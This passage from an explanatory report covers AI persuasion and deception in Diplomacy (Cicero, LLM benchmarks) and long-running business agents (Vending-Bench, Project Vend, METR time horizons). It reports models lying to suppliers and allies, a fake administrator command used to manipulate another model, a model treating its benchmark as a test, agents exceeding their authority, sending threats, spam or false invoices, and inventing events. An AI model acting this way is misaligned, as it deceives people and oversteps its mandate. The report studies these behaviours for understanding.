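People and Cicero each tried to persuade in roughly 8% of their messages. When the listener was human, people succeeded about twice as often as Cicero.

| Sender and listener | Messages | Apparent broken commitments | Successful share of persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
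| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.58%) | 7.0% |

Some of the gap may reflect distrust of machines rather than weak arguments. By the end of a game, players' guesses about which opponents were programs reached an F-score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.81. Even people playing Cicero for the first time reached 0.77. In Meta's trial, where nobody had warned the players, Cicero had passed as human. Cicero's design may also have lowered its score. It chose its proposals from moves the listener was already fairly likely to make, and a suggestion that matches the listener's existing plan cannot count as successful persuasion.

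In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the researchers, attributes Cicero's success to its knowledge of "what moves to make". That knowledge could also make its messages persuasive. In a test game against one of Cicero's developers, which Bakhtin and colleagues reproduce, Cicero played France and was trying to keep Tunis, which Turkey was demanding. Cicero pointed out that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead, but Turkey called them impossible targets. Cicero then gave a route for Turkey's fleet, from Greece through the Ionian Sea to the Tyrrhenian Sea and on to Rome in the autumn, and Turkey gave way. Cicero persuaded Turkey by finding it a good plan, so its success in this exchange can't be credited to strategy or conversation alone.

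### Broken promises and suspected lies

Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to humans, while humans did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other. But Cicero also wrote about twice as many messages per seat, and extra messages can lower the rate per message without making a player more reliable. The detector flagged 1.3 broken commitments per seat per game for Cicero and 1.4 for people, a difference that means nothing when about half of the flags are false. The share of promises broken would be a fairer measure than either rate.

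The detector also misses some of the most common lies, such as false offers of alliance, because it checks only moves and looks back only one message. When a human playing Italy told Cicero, playing Turkey, that they were open to working together against Austria, the detector could not recognise the offer as deceitful. The figures therefore probably understate how much people deceived.

The players had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. But their suspicions were a poor guide to actual lying. Senders labelled 45 of their messages to other humans as lies. Players suspected 162 messages from other humans, but only five of them were among those 45. The 14.4% is therefore better evidence of players' trust in Cicero than of Cicero's honesty.

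People also lied more to Cicero than to other humans. They labelled 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, or 5.3%, against 2.0% of their messages to humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these rates as 3.7% and 0.6% because they divide both counts by all the messages people sent, although far more of those messages went to Cicero. They suggest that people expected Cicero not to hold grudges. This was partly right, since Cicero's estimate of a position's long-term value ignored the conversation.

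### Two meanings of honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They meant that Cicero used intents to base its messages on the orders it was planning at the time.

In a Reddit question-and-answer session in December 2022, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, added that Cicero did not always follow through because it might change its mind, but that it "does not intentionally lie". Andrew Goff, an expert player on the project, wrote there that it had only ever "lied" by accident.

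Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game transcripts and called Cicero "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth, so a system can deceive without having beliefs or intentions of its own. They argue that the behaviour creates the risk, whatever is happening inside the program. They add that even critics who think language models merely play roles or predict the next word need some way to distinguish output that misleads people from output that informs them.

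Park and colleagues' main example is a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea if anyone attacked. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to go ahead. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero had agreed to the attack before it reassured England. That order of events is hard to explain as a change of mind.

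Cicero's design offers another explanation. The planner fixed orders only for the current turn, while a promise about what Cicero would do if somebody attacked concerned something that might never happen. The language model may have produced the reassurance by imitating people, who often reassure a neighbour just before attacking. Bakhtin and colleagues warned that humans rarely announce hostile plans honestly, which left the model few examples to follow when Cicero meant to attack. If so, no part of the program set out to fool England. But England was still misled to Cicero's advantage, and the filter that discarded strategically harmful messages would have tended to remove a warning.

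That filter made Cicero deceptive at least some of the time under Park and colleagues' definition, because it selected messages by their effect on the listener. Noam Brown of Meta conceded something close to this. Screenshot Media's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* quotes him as saying that deception "exists on a spectrum", that the team filtered out the extreme forms, and that the bot would "strategically leave out information". Goff told VICE that Cicero did not volunteer its plans but usually answered honestly when asked about them. Goff also said it played better when it did not lie, even if it openly announced an attack.

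Another of Park and colleagues' examples is weaker. After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it falsely replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues think this may have increased the player's trust. But a network trained on human chat could easily produce this excuse without any strategy, and a single remark is not a systematic pattern. The players had a more lasting false belief, that all their opponents were human. Meta's researchers were responsible for that belief, because they chose not to tell the players they were facing an AI.

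### When a sincere player changes plans

In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked the human playing Russia despite their non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then turn on Austria. Cicero may well have planned to keep the peace when it made the agreement.

Park and colleagues count a commitment as honest only if the speaker means it at the time and then keeps it. Meta's defence covers only the first condition, though an ally cares at least as much about whether Cicero's orders match what it promised. Mike Lewis, another member of the team, wrote on Twitter that Cicero was designed to "never intentionally backstab", and that its messages corresponded to actions it "currently plans to take".

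Wongkamjan and colleagues also count an unannounced change of plan as deception, even if nobody meant to deceive. Suppose Germany promises England that it will move to Sweden, then moves to Denmark to guard against France without telling England. England may waste a move supporting a German attack that never comes. People also do this, often without regarding it as lying. Experts identified 16 lies in a sample of 1,611 human messages, and the senders had not marked 13 of them as lies. One player, as France, agreed to keep Burgundy clear, labelled the message truthful and then moved into Burgundy.

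A sincere message followed by a change of plan is not a lie, but it can still be deceptive if the speaker lets the listener think the plan is firmer than it is. If the event agent tells the caterer "the job is yours", means it, and keeps checking every hour for a cheaper offer, its message is accurate as a report of its current plan but misleading as a promise. Cicero similarly recalculated its plan after every message, would drop an ally for a small gain, and had no rule requiring it to warn the ally first. Diplomacy players at least know that promises in the game are provisional, but a caterer would not expect that.

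Both sides therefore overstated their case. Lewis's "never" applies only to the orders Cicero was planning as it wrote, and even then its messages did not always match its plans. "Expert liar" suggests that Cicero lied unusually well or unusually often, but Park and colleagues collected examples without estimating how common they were. By the best available counts, which are weak, Cicero broke its promises about as often as humans did.

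### Language models without special training

Cicero depended on a specialised planner and tens of thousands of human games, but general language models can now play Diplomacy from written instructions alone. In June 2025, Alex Duffy launched Every's *AI Diplomacy*, in which 18 models competed on a live stream. Duffy's impression was that OpenAI's o3 schemed and manipulated, while Anthropic's Claude models often chose peace over victory.

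Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a more controlled test in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, which they published at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in March 2026. Their scaffold, the software around the model, describes the board in text, lists the legal moves, keeps a private diary for each player, and tracks whether each player regards the others as allies or enemies. The models exchange messages and then submit orders, with no separate planner to link the two.

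In the main benchmark, the tested model always played France, and six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, played the other powers. Each model played 20 games, which ended by 1925 at the latest. Its score combined years survived, supply centres held and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2, followed by Moonshot's Kimi-K2 at 40.6, and the smallest models scored around 30. The top two scores had margins of error above three points, too wide to rank the two models. Without negotiation, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by a clearer 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suspect that good relationships made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies, but they did not test this explanation directly.

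The instructions strongly affected the results. After the researchers told the models to play aggressively and gave them more guidance on orders, Devstral-Small's wins as France rose from three games in ten to nine. Even the standard instructions were to pursue "world domination" and expand aggressively, so a betrayal in these games is weak evidence of how the same model would treat someone in an ordinary negotiation, such as a caterer.

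To measure promise-keeping, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o find promises in the messages and another decide whether the next orders kept them. Over eight games per model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 51%, with Qwen3 and Mistral-Small in between. These figures are not comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, not of promises. The judge also counted phrases such as "Let's..." as implicit agreements. In a reliability check on 50 messages, three GPT-4o judges with different settings agreed only moderately. Because all three were GPT-4o, the check could not reveal mistakes they shared.

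Many of the broken promises may have been mistakes. The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's units, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues see this as a sign that models understand the strategic drawbacks of a promise. A simpler explanation is that support orders are hard to write correctly, while staying neutral takes no skill. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, and the researchers name support orders as a particular problem. Models also had to summarize their agreements for themselves before choosing orders, so a promise could be left out of the summary.

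Some betrayals were clearly deliberate. Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless Italy withdrew two armies. Italy, played by Devstral-Small, complied. France later invaded anyway, after noting in its diary that the move would disrupt Italy and prepare for further expansion. By contrast, when Kimi-K2 played Turkey against o3, it gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire although it could have defended the city, and o3 went on to eliminate Turkey.

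Duffy and colleagues also tested persuasion by having all six other powers label Turkey an enemy. Mistral-Small played those six, and various models took turns as Turkey, with instructions to use a particular method. Lies and apologies worked better than reason or appeals to fairness and empathy. A fake administrator's command succeeded in 31% of attempts and lies in 11%. An attempt counted as a success if Mistral-Small changed the label "enemy" to something milder, even if it then played no differently. The 31% figure also shows how easily one small model could be tricked by a command that a human player would probably ignore. Duffy and colleagues left games against people to future work.

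For *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics, including reasoning, compliments, apologies and reassurance, in about 4,000 games between people. Players who used more of each tactic tended to gain more supply centres in the same game year. The correlation was strongest for discussing specific moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains. Success could also lead to more negotiation, since a player who is doing well may have more allies to talk to.

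Li and colleagues then took 1,000 negotiations from the human games and had three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, write a reply in each. All three used less reassurance than people and shared fewer personal thoughts. The model whose tactics differed most from people's had been trained mainly for mathematical and coding reasoning. Further training on 18,420 messages from successful human players brought all three closer to the human mix of tactics. The models wrote their replies outside any live game, so the experiment does not show whether the more human style would have won them allies or supply centres.

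## How do agents keep to a goal for weeks while dealing with people?

The language models that played Diplomacy relied on their scaffold for a list of legal moves and a private diary. An agent that runs a shop or organises an event relies on its scaffold much more, because the job produces far more text than the model can process at once.

### One turn of the loop

A language model on its own receives text, produces text and stops. The scaffold turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. It sends the model the goal, a record of recent events and a list of tools, such as sending an email or checking a bank balance. The model writes its reasoning and then a tool call, a line in a fixed format that specifies a tool and its inputs. The scaffold carries out the call, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. In one turn, the event agent might read the caterer's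 reply, decide that $58 a head is too much, and send a counter-offer of $50.

The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so everything it needs to know about the job must be in the text it receives. Its context window, the most text it can take in at once, limits the length of that text. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine business and gave them only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, roughly 22,000 words. The test's successor allows 69,000 tokens, according to the summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, but a single run produces 60 to 100 million.

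The scaffold therefore has to shorten the record. It can drop the oldest messages, but this removes the promise to the caterer along with everything else from week two. It can have the model write a summary, but this keeps the promise only if the model identified it as important in week two. It can also let the model save notes in files. A note preserves the exact wording, but if nothing in the agent's context mentions the promise, the agent has no reason to look for the note.

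Backlund and Petersson's agents had a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a database they could search by meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day and never read one back. Backlund and Petersson point out that writing the summaries may still have helped it reason. The one person who tried the task used the scratchpad more sparingly, for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers.

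An agent can also delegate part of the job to a sub-agent, which has its own loop and context window and reports back at the end. This keeps the details out of the main agent's window, but the sub-agent has only the information in its instructions. If the event agent hands over the catering correspondence without mentioning the promise about the kitchen, the sub-agent will negotiate as if nobody had made it. In Vending-Bench, a sub-agent stood in for the worker who fills the machine and collects the cash. Sonnet often questioned it afterwards about what it had done, while other models generally gave it a task and didn't follow up. Researchers have begun to measure how much information is lost in such handovers. *The Agent Board* (2026) lists a benchmark called Handoff Debt, which tests how much a coding agent has to rediscover when it takes over an interrupted task.

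### Which step earned the reward?

Developers train models for this work with reinforcement learning on many-step tasks. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes every step of an above-average attempt more likely and every step of a below-average attempt less likely. For example, if an agent organizes a reading that fills the room, training reinforces the email that checked the venue's capacity, but also the email that annoyed the caterer. Working out which steps contributed to the score is known as the credit assignment problem.

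Averaging over many attempts can in principle show which steps helped, because useful steps turn up more often in the successful attempts. Suppose that checking the capacity early raises the chance of a full room from 30% to 50%. If the difference has to be twice its standard error, about 50 attempts with the check and 50 without it are enough to distinguish the effect from luck. If the check raises the chance only to 32%, training needs more than 4,000 of each. A value function, which estimates future reward, reduces the number of attempts needed. Its estimate rises as soon as the venue signs, so training can credit the steps just before the signature without waiting three months for the event.

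Dealing with people makes training harder. An agent can retry a coding exercise thousands of times from the same starting point, but it can't repeat a negotiation with a real caterer under the same conditions. Developers can use simulated people instead, but the agent then learns what works on the simulation, which may not work on real people. Lewis and colleagues' early bargaining bot learned to repeat its demands until its simulated partner gave in, but real people walked away.

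### Small errors over many steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing a 100-step job. If it notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 goes wrong for good, and the chance rises to about 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰). Repair is easier for a coding agent, which can run a test and restore an old file, than for the event agent, which can't unsend an email that offered the caterer $70 a head.

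The same arithmetic gives the longest job an agent can do at a chosen success rate, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Here p is the chance of getting a step right, s is the required chance of finishing the whole job, and H is the number of steps. With s at 50%, an agent with p = 0.99 can complete about 69 steps, and one with p = 0.999 can complete about 693. The second agent would score less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps. So progress can seem to slow on short tests while the length of job that agents can complete keeps growing quickly.

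The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words paired with numbers. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of this group, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had the correct total in fewer than half its runs.

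The models became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the worse a model did at turn 100. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at that point with a clean history, got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because a language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and a string of mistakes is most likely to be followed by another.

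The models in these experiments answered without writing out any reasoning first. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not have the problem, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Deleting old turns also reduced the problem, but telling a model to check its own work did not fully solve it. Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest models tested, could do no more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 did 2,176, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 432.

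Adding up numbers is much more clear-cut than organising an event. One slip makes the total wrong for good, but an organiser can often make up for a clumsy email by apologising, and a job that involves people may have several good plans. Sinha and colleagues accept that success at their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. But they also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including one set in a simulated online shop.

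### A vending machine in meltdown

Vending-Bench shows what can happen when an agent makes an error early in a long job and doesn't repair it. The agent runs a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers on the web, orders stock by email and sets the prices. The people it deals with are all simulated. In the original version, GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies using real information about their products, and a formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, the weather and the day of the week.

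Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. The human, who had five hours and a single run, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, and every model had runs that failed, often after the same small mistake. A supplier would email the agent the day an order should arrive, and the agent would tell its sub-agent to stock the machine that morning. The sub-agent would report that the goods weren't there, but they came later in the day, so the agent only had to check again in the afternoon.

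In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, then wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime when the $2 fee kept leaving the account. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent daily threats to a supplier that had delivered the goods, and shortened its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second. In another run, o3-mini started to write its tool calls as ordinary sentences, which the scaffold could not carry out, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Agents rarely recovered from such failures, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did after announcing that its business had failed. Hundreds of messages later, it inferred from the date on an old email that its goods had arrived, and went on to sell some.

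Backlund and Petersson tested whether the models broke down because their input had grown too long. Across nine models, the day sales stopped was barely correlated (0.17) with the day the context window filled up. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full. This is good evidence that long input isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out forgetting, since old messages start to drop out only once the window is full. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with a 60,000-token window did worse than agents with a 10,000-token window. That is weak evidence against forgetting, because there were only five runs per setting and the results were very uneven.

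The delivery mistake didn't require forgetting, because Haiku stopped selling on day 8 on average and its context window didn't fill until day 32. It misread its situation and kept acting on the misreading. The alarmed emails accumulating in its history may have made further ones more likely, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, but nobody tested this by cleaning up the history.

### Better at staying on task, and now tested on price

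Andon Labs made the simulated people in *Vending-Bench 2* harder to deal with than those in its original test. Suppliers may overcharge, or agree to one thing and deliver another. Even honest ones try to get the best price they can. A reliable supplier can go out of business, deliveries can run late, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders, and its score is the money in its account after a simulated year.

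In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol second, with $14,428, at about an eighth of Astra's running cost. Claude Opus 5 made $11,182, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. The earlier Grok 4.3 had ended its year with $35. These scores aren't comparable with scores from the first Vending-Bench, which ran for a set number of messages and counted unsold stock.

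The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, so the collapses of 2025 no longer determine which model ranks first. Andon Labs finds that they also get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding a better supplier. They still have plenty of room to improve, since the benchmark's designers once calculated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, four times Astra's result. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* also lists the scores, but it takes them from the public leaderboard, so they are not a second measurement.

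Weaker bargainers lose money by being too trusting or too suspicious. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that GPT-5.1 was too trusting. Claude Fable 5.2, which came only 12th when it took the test in November 2026, was too suspicious. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), relays Andon Labs' explanation that the model knew it was being tested and even recalled details from the paper about the test. It mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also haggled weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

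Fable 5.2 was partly right, because the published description of the benchmark does mention dishonest suppliers and sudden bankruptcies. But its behaviour makes the score hard to interpret. A model that treats its suppliers as fictional may order more boldly from real ones, or it may be just as timid with them. The low rank doesn't reflect a lack of general ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts Fable 5.2 among the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. On real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, though, none of the six models compared, including these two, met the standard that Hong set for an employee.

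Honesty can also reduce income in the simulation. Several of the high-scoring models got lower prices by lying to suppliers about rival quotes. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no such deception by Claude Opus 4.8, which earned less than its predecessors. Honesty can't explain the whole difference, because Opus 4.8 was also weak at dealing with adversarial agents, and a supplier who cheats costs a buyer the same amount whether or not the buyer is honest.

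### The shop that could not say no

Simulated suppliers haggle with an agent, but real customers may also tease it for fun, as they did in Project Vend. For that project, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and prices, talked to customers on Slack, and kept notes because the full history would not fit in its context window. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces its instructions, which set a clear goal of generating profits and included a warning that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

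Claudius lost money, and much of the loss came from what customers talked it into. The staff persuaded it to hand out discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted and give some things away, including a tungsten cube. After somebody jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others joined in, and Claudius bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It did refuse requests for harmful items, but Anthropic suspects that its training as a helpful assistant made it too quick to agree to anything that seemed harmless.

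Claudius also lost money when customers weren't pressuring it. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a soft drink available online for $15, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also planned poorly when it charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge where the drink was free. For a while, Claudius told customers to pay into an account that it had made up.

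The discounts for employees involved both bad judgement and a failure to stick to a decision. When a customer pointed out that nearly everyone who used the shop was an employee, Claudius agreed and announced it would abolish the discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. The announcement was only text, like the event agent's promise of a kitchen, and nothing in the checkout system enforced it. By then Claudius's history also contained many friendly conversations that had ended in a discount.

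At the end of March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, and when somebody corrected it, it threatened to find another company to restock the shop. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after its notes recorded an invented meeting with the security team that explained its behavior as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic never worked out what triggered the episode. As in Vending-Bench, the agent built on its own false statement, and here the notes that should have kept it on track contained an invented event.

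### Paperwork helps more than a boss

In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and opened branches in New York and London. Claudius got software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser and a reminder tool. It could always see what it had paid for an item, and it could take payment before placing an order. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare.

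Making Claudius follow a procedure was among the most useful changes. Before answering a request for a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. The extra steps gave Claudius a chance to catch mistakes before a customer saw them, while they were still easy to fix.

Giving Claudius a manager helped less. A second agent, Seymour Cash, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved roughly eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. A checker can repair nine errors in ten only if it doesn't make the same errors. Seymour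 and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, so having one check the other's decisions added little.

The second phase is weak evidence that any particular change made the shop harder to persuade, because the model, tools and instructions all changed, there was no control group, and the staff had grown tired of pressing for discounts. When staff tried something new, they often succeeded. One employee got both agents to agree to a contract for onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents dropped it only after a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another reported thefts from the fridge, and Claudius offered them a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire. A third claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted to name the new manager "Big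 Dawg". Claudius accepted this and ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had been elected the shop's actual chief executive.

Anthropic concludes that Claudius became much better at doing business with people who acted in good faith, but stayed vulnerable to those who didn't. The onion contract, the job offer and the election each took only a short conversation, so a longer memory would not have prevented them.

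### Ten turns with a customer, or weeks with visitors

Customer service poses a similar problem that researchers can test repeatedly. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer of a company such as an airline. The agent has to use the company's tools to help the customer while following the company's written rules. If the customer pleads for a refund that the rules forbid, the agent has to refuse. The test scores what the agent changed in the company's database, so a polite conversation that ends in a forbidden refund counts as a failure. In τ²-bench, the simulated customer has tools too, and the agent may need to talk the customer through a repair, such as changing a setting on a phone.

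Conversations in τ-bench and τ²-bench are short, at about 10 turns compared with about 2,000 in Vending-Bench 2, according to a slide from AI Engineer's conference (AI Engineer, 2026). Failures therefore come mostly from breaking a rule, misunderstanding the customer or using a tool wrongly, and rarely from forgetting. To measure reliability, τ-bench also reports how often an agent completes the same task on all of several attempts. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would pass eight attempts in a row only 43% of the time, if the attempts were independent. A company with thousands of customers would notice the difference, particularly if some customers learn that they can ask again after a refusal.

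In the AI Village, the AI Digest project behind the reading in the San Francisco park, agents worked for weeks while real people could interrupt them at any time. The agents struggled mainly with memory and planning, as with the invented budget. Visitors both distracted and corrected them, so an agent that ignored everything visitors said would have been harder to distract but would have gone on believing in the budget for longer.

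### Finding customers from nothing

Claudius had customers near its fridge from its first day. By late 2026, companies were testing whether agents could find their own customers. In July, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* described an agent that took over a small phone app for 24 hours with $350 and instructions to grow the business. The agent made some sound improvements to the software, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach users. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue.

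Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) repeated the experiment with seven models, giving each $300 and 72 hours. None earned anything, and some sent spam or false invoices to strangers. Almost all chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight. Backlund and Petersson had seen milder inactivity in 2025. When they removed the simulation's $2 daily fee, sales did not go up, because the agent tended to wait for the next day instead of working.

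Location may matter as much as the model. In May, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported on a Stockholm café that Andon Labs leased and handed to an agent named Mona, with a budget and full authority to run it. Unlike a new website, a café has passers-by, and perhaps a few extra visitors who are curious about its manager.

The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, let the agents choose what business to run. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies, with $1,000 per company. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies opened on 30 November. They could advertise but not write to strangers, and they had to deliver within 24 hours and refund customers readily. All 15 lost money.

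| Model | Sales | Average loss per company |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first in a 77-hour test of AI-run companies without selling anything. It had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributes more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Nobody had persuaded it to change its goal, and 77 hours is too short for much forgetting, so if this was a failure, it was one of planning. The scoring also favoured doing nothing. Advertising costs money on the first day and may bring in customers for months, so results after 77 hours include all of the cost and very little of the benefit. Claude's company, which sold funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503, more than any other. The test was too short to show whether it was a bad business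 or just a new one.

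## How is the length of task that an agent can finish measured?

All 15 of Andon Labs' companies lost money, so it is hard to tell from these results how demanding a job each model could have finished. METR's time horizon measures this by how many hours a human would need for the tasks a model can finish, usually with a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure because AI systems' test scores were rising fast but it was unclear what they meant for real work.

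### Timing people, then running agents

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 contains 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. A typical task is to write a particular function or train a program to classify data. A scoring program marks each result pass or fail.

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. As Nguyen and Fithian explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), people typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. With two times, this is the square root of their product, so successes after two and eight hours give a human time of four hours. METR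 uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that have no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded.

The people in these trials have never seen the project before, so METR compares a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would probably finish sooner.

A task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one in an hour. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

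The agent then attempts every task about six to eight times.

### From passes to hours

METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls with human time along an S-shaped logistic curve. The formula is simplest in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, because p is 50% when t equals h. β (beta) determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β to the agent's passes and fails, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

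Solving for t gives the time horizon at any other success rate:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Two agents can have the same 50% horizon, h = 120 minutes, but different values of β. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, so an agent with β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 120 × 0.25, or 30 minutes. With β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is only about 12 minutes. The second agent is less reliable on tasks shorter than 120 minutes and more reliable on longer ones. On an eight-hour task, it has a 30% chance of success, compared with 20% for the first.

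The lower β is realistic. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. A user who needs an 80% success rate can therefore rely on this model for tasks of about an hour.

A business would often want an agent to succeed 99% of the time. With h = 120, the formula gives a 99% horizon of 73 seconds at β = 1 and about three seconds at β = 0.6. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

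The 50% figure is an average across tasks, not the agent's chance of success on each one. METR looked at a GPT-5 agent, whose horizon it then estimated at two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

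This limits how much a second attempt helps. If each attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, trying twice would raise the success rate from 50% to 75%. With GPT-5's pattern, and those odds only on the middle third of tasks, the rate would rise to only about 58%.

### How fast the horizon has grown

In March 2025, METR reported that the longest time horizon among AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling times depend on both the suite and the starting year.

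| Models released since | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth was faster in the later years on both suites. The difference between the columns comes mostly from the new mix of tasks. On the enlarged suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the same history looked steeper. (METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, which is why the first row hardly changes.)

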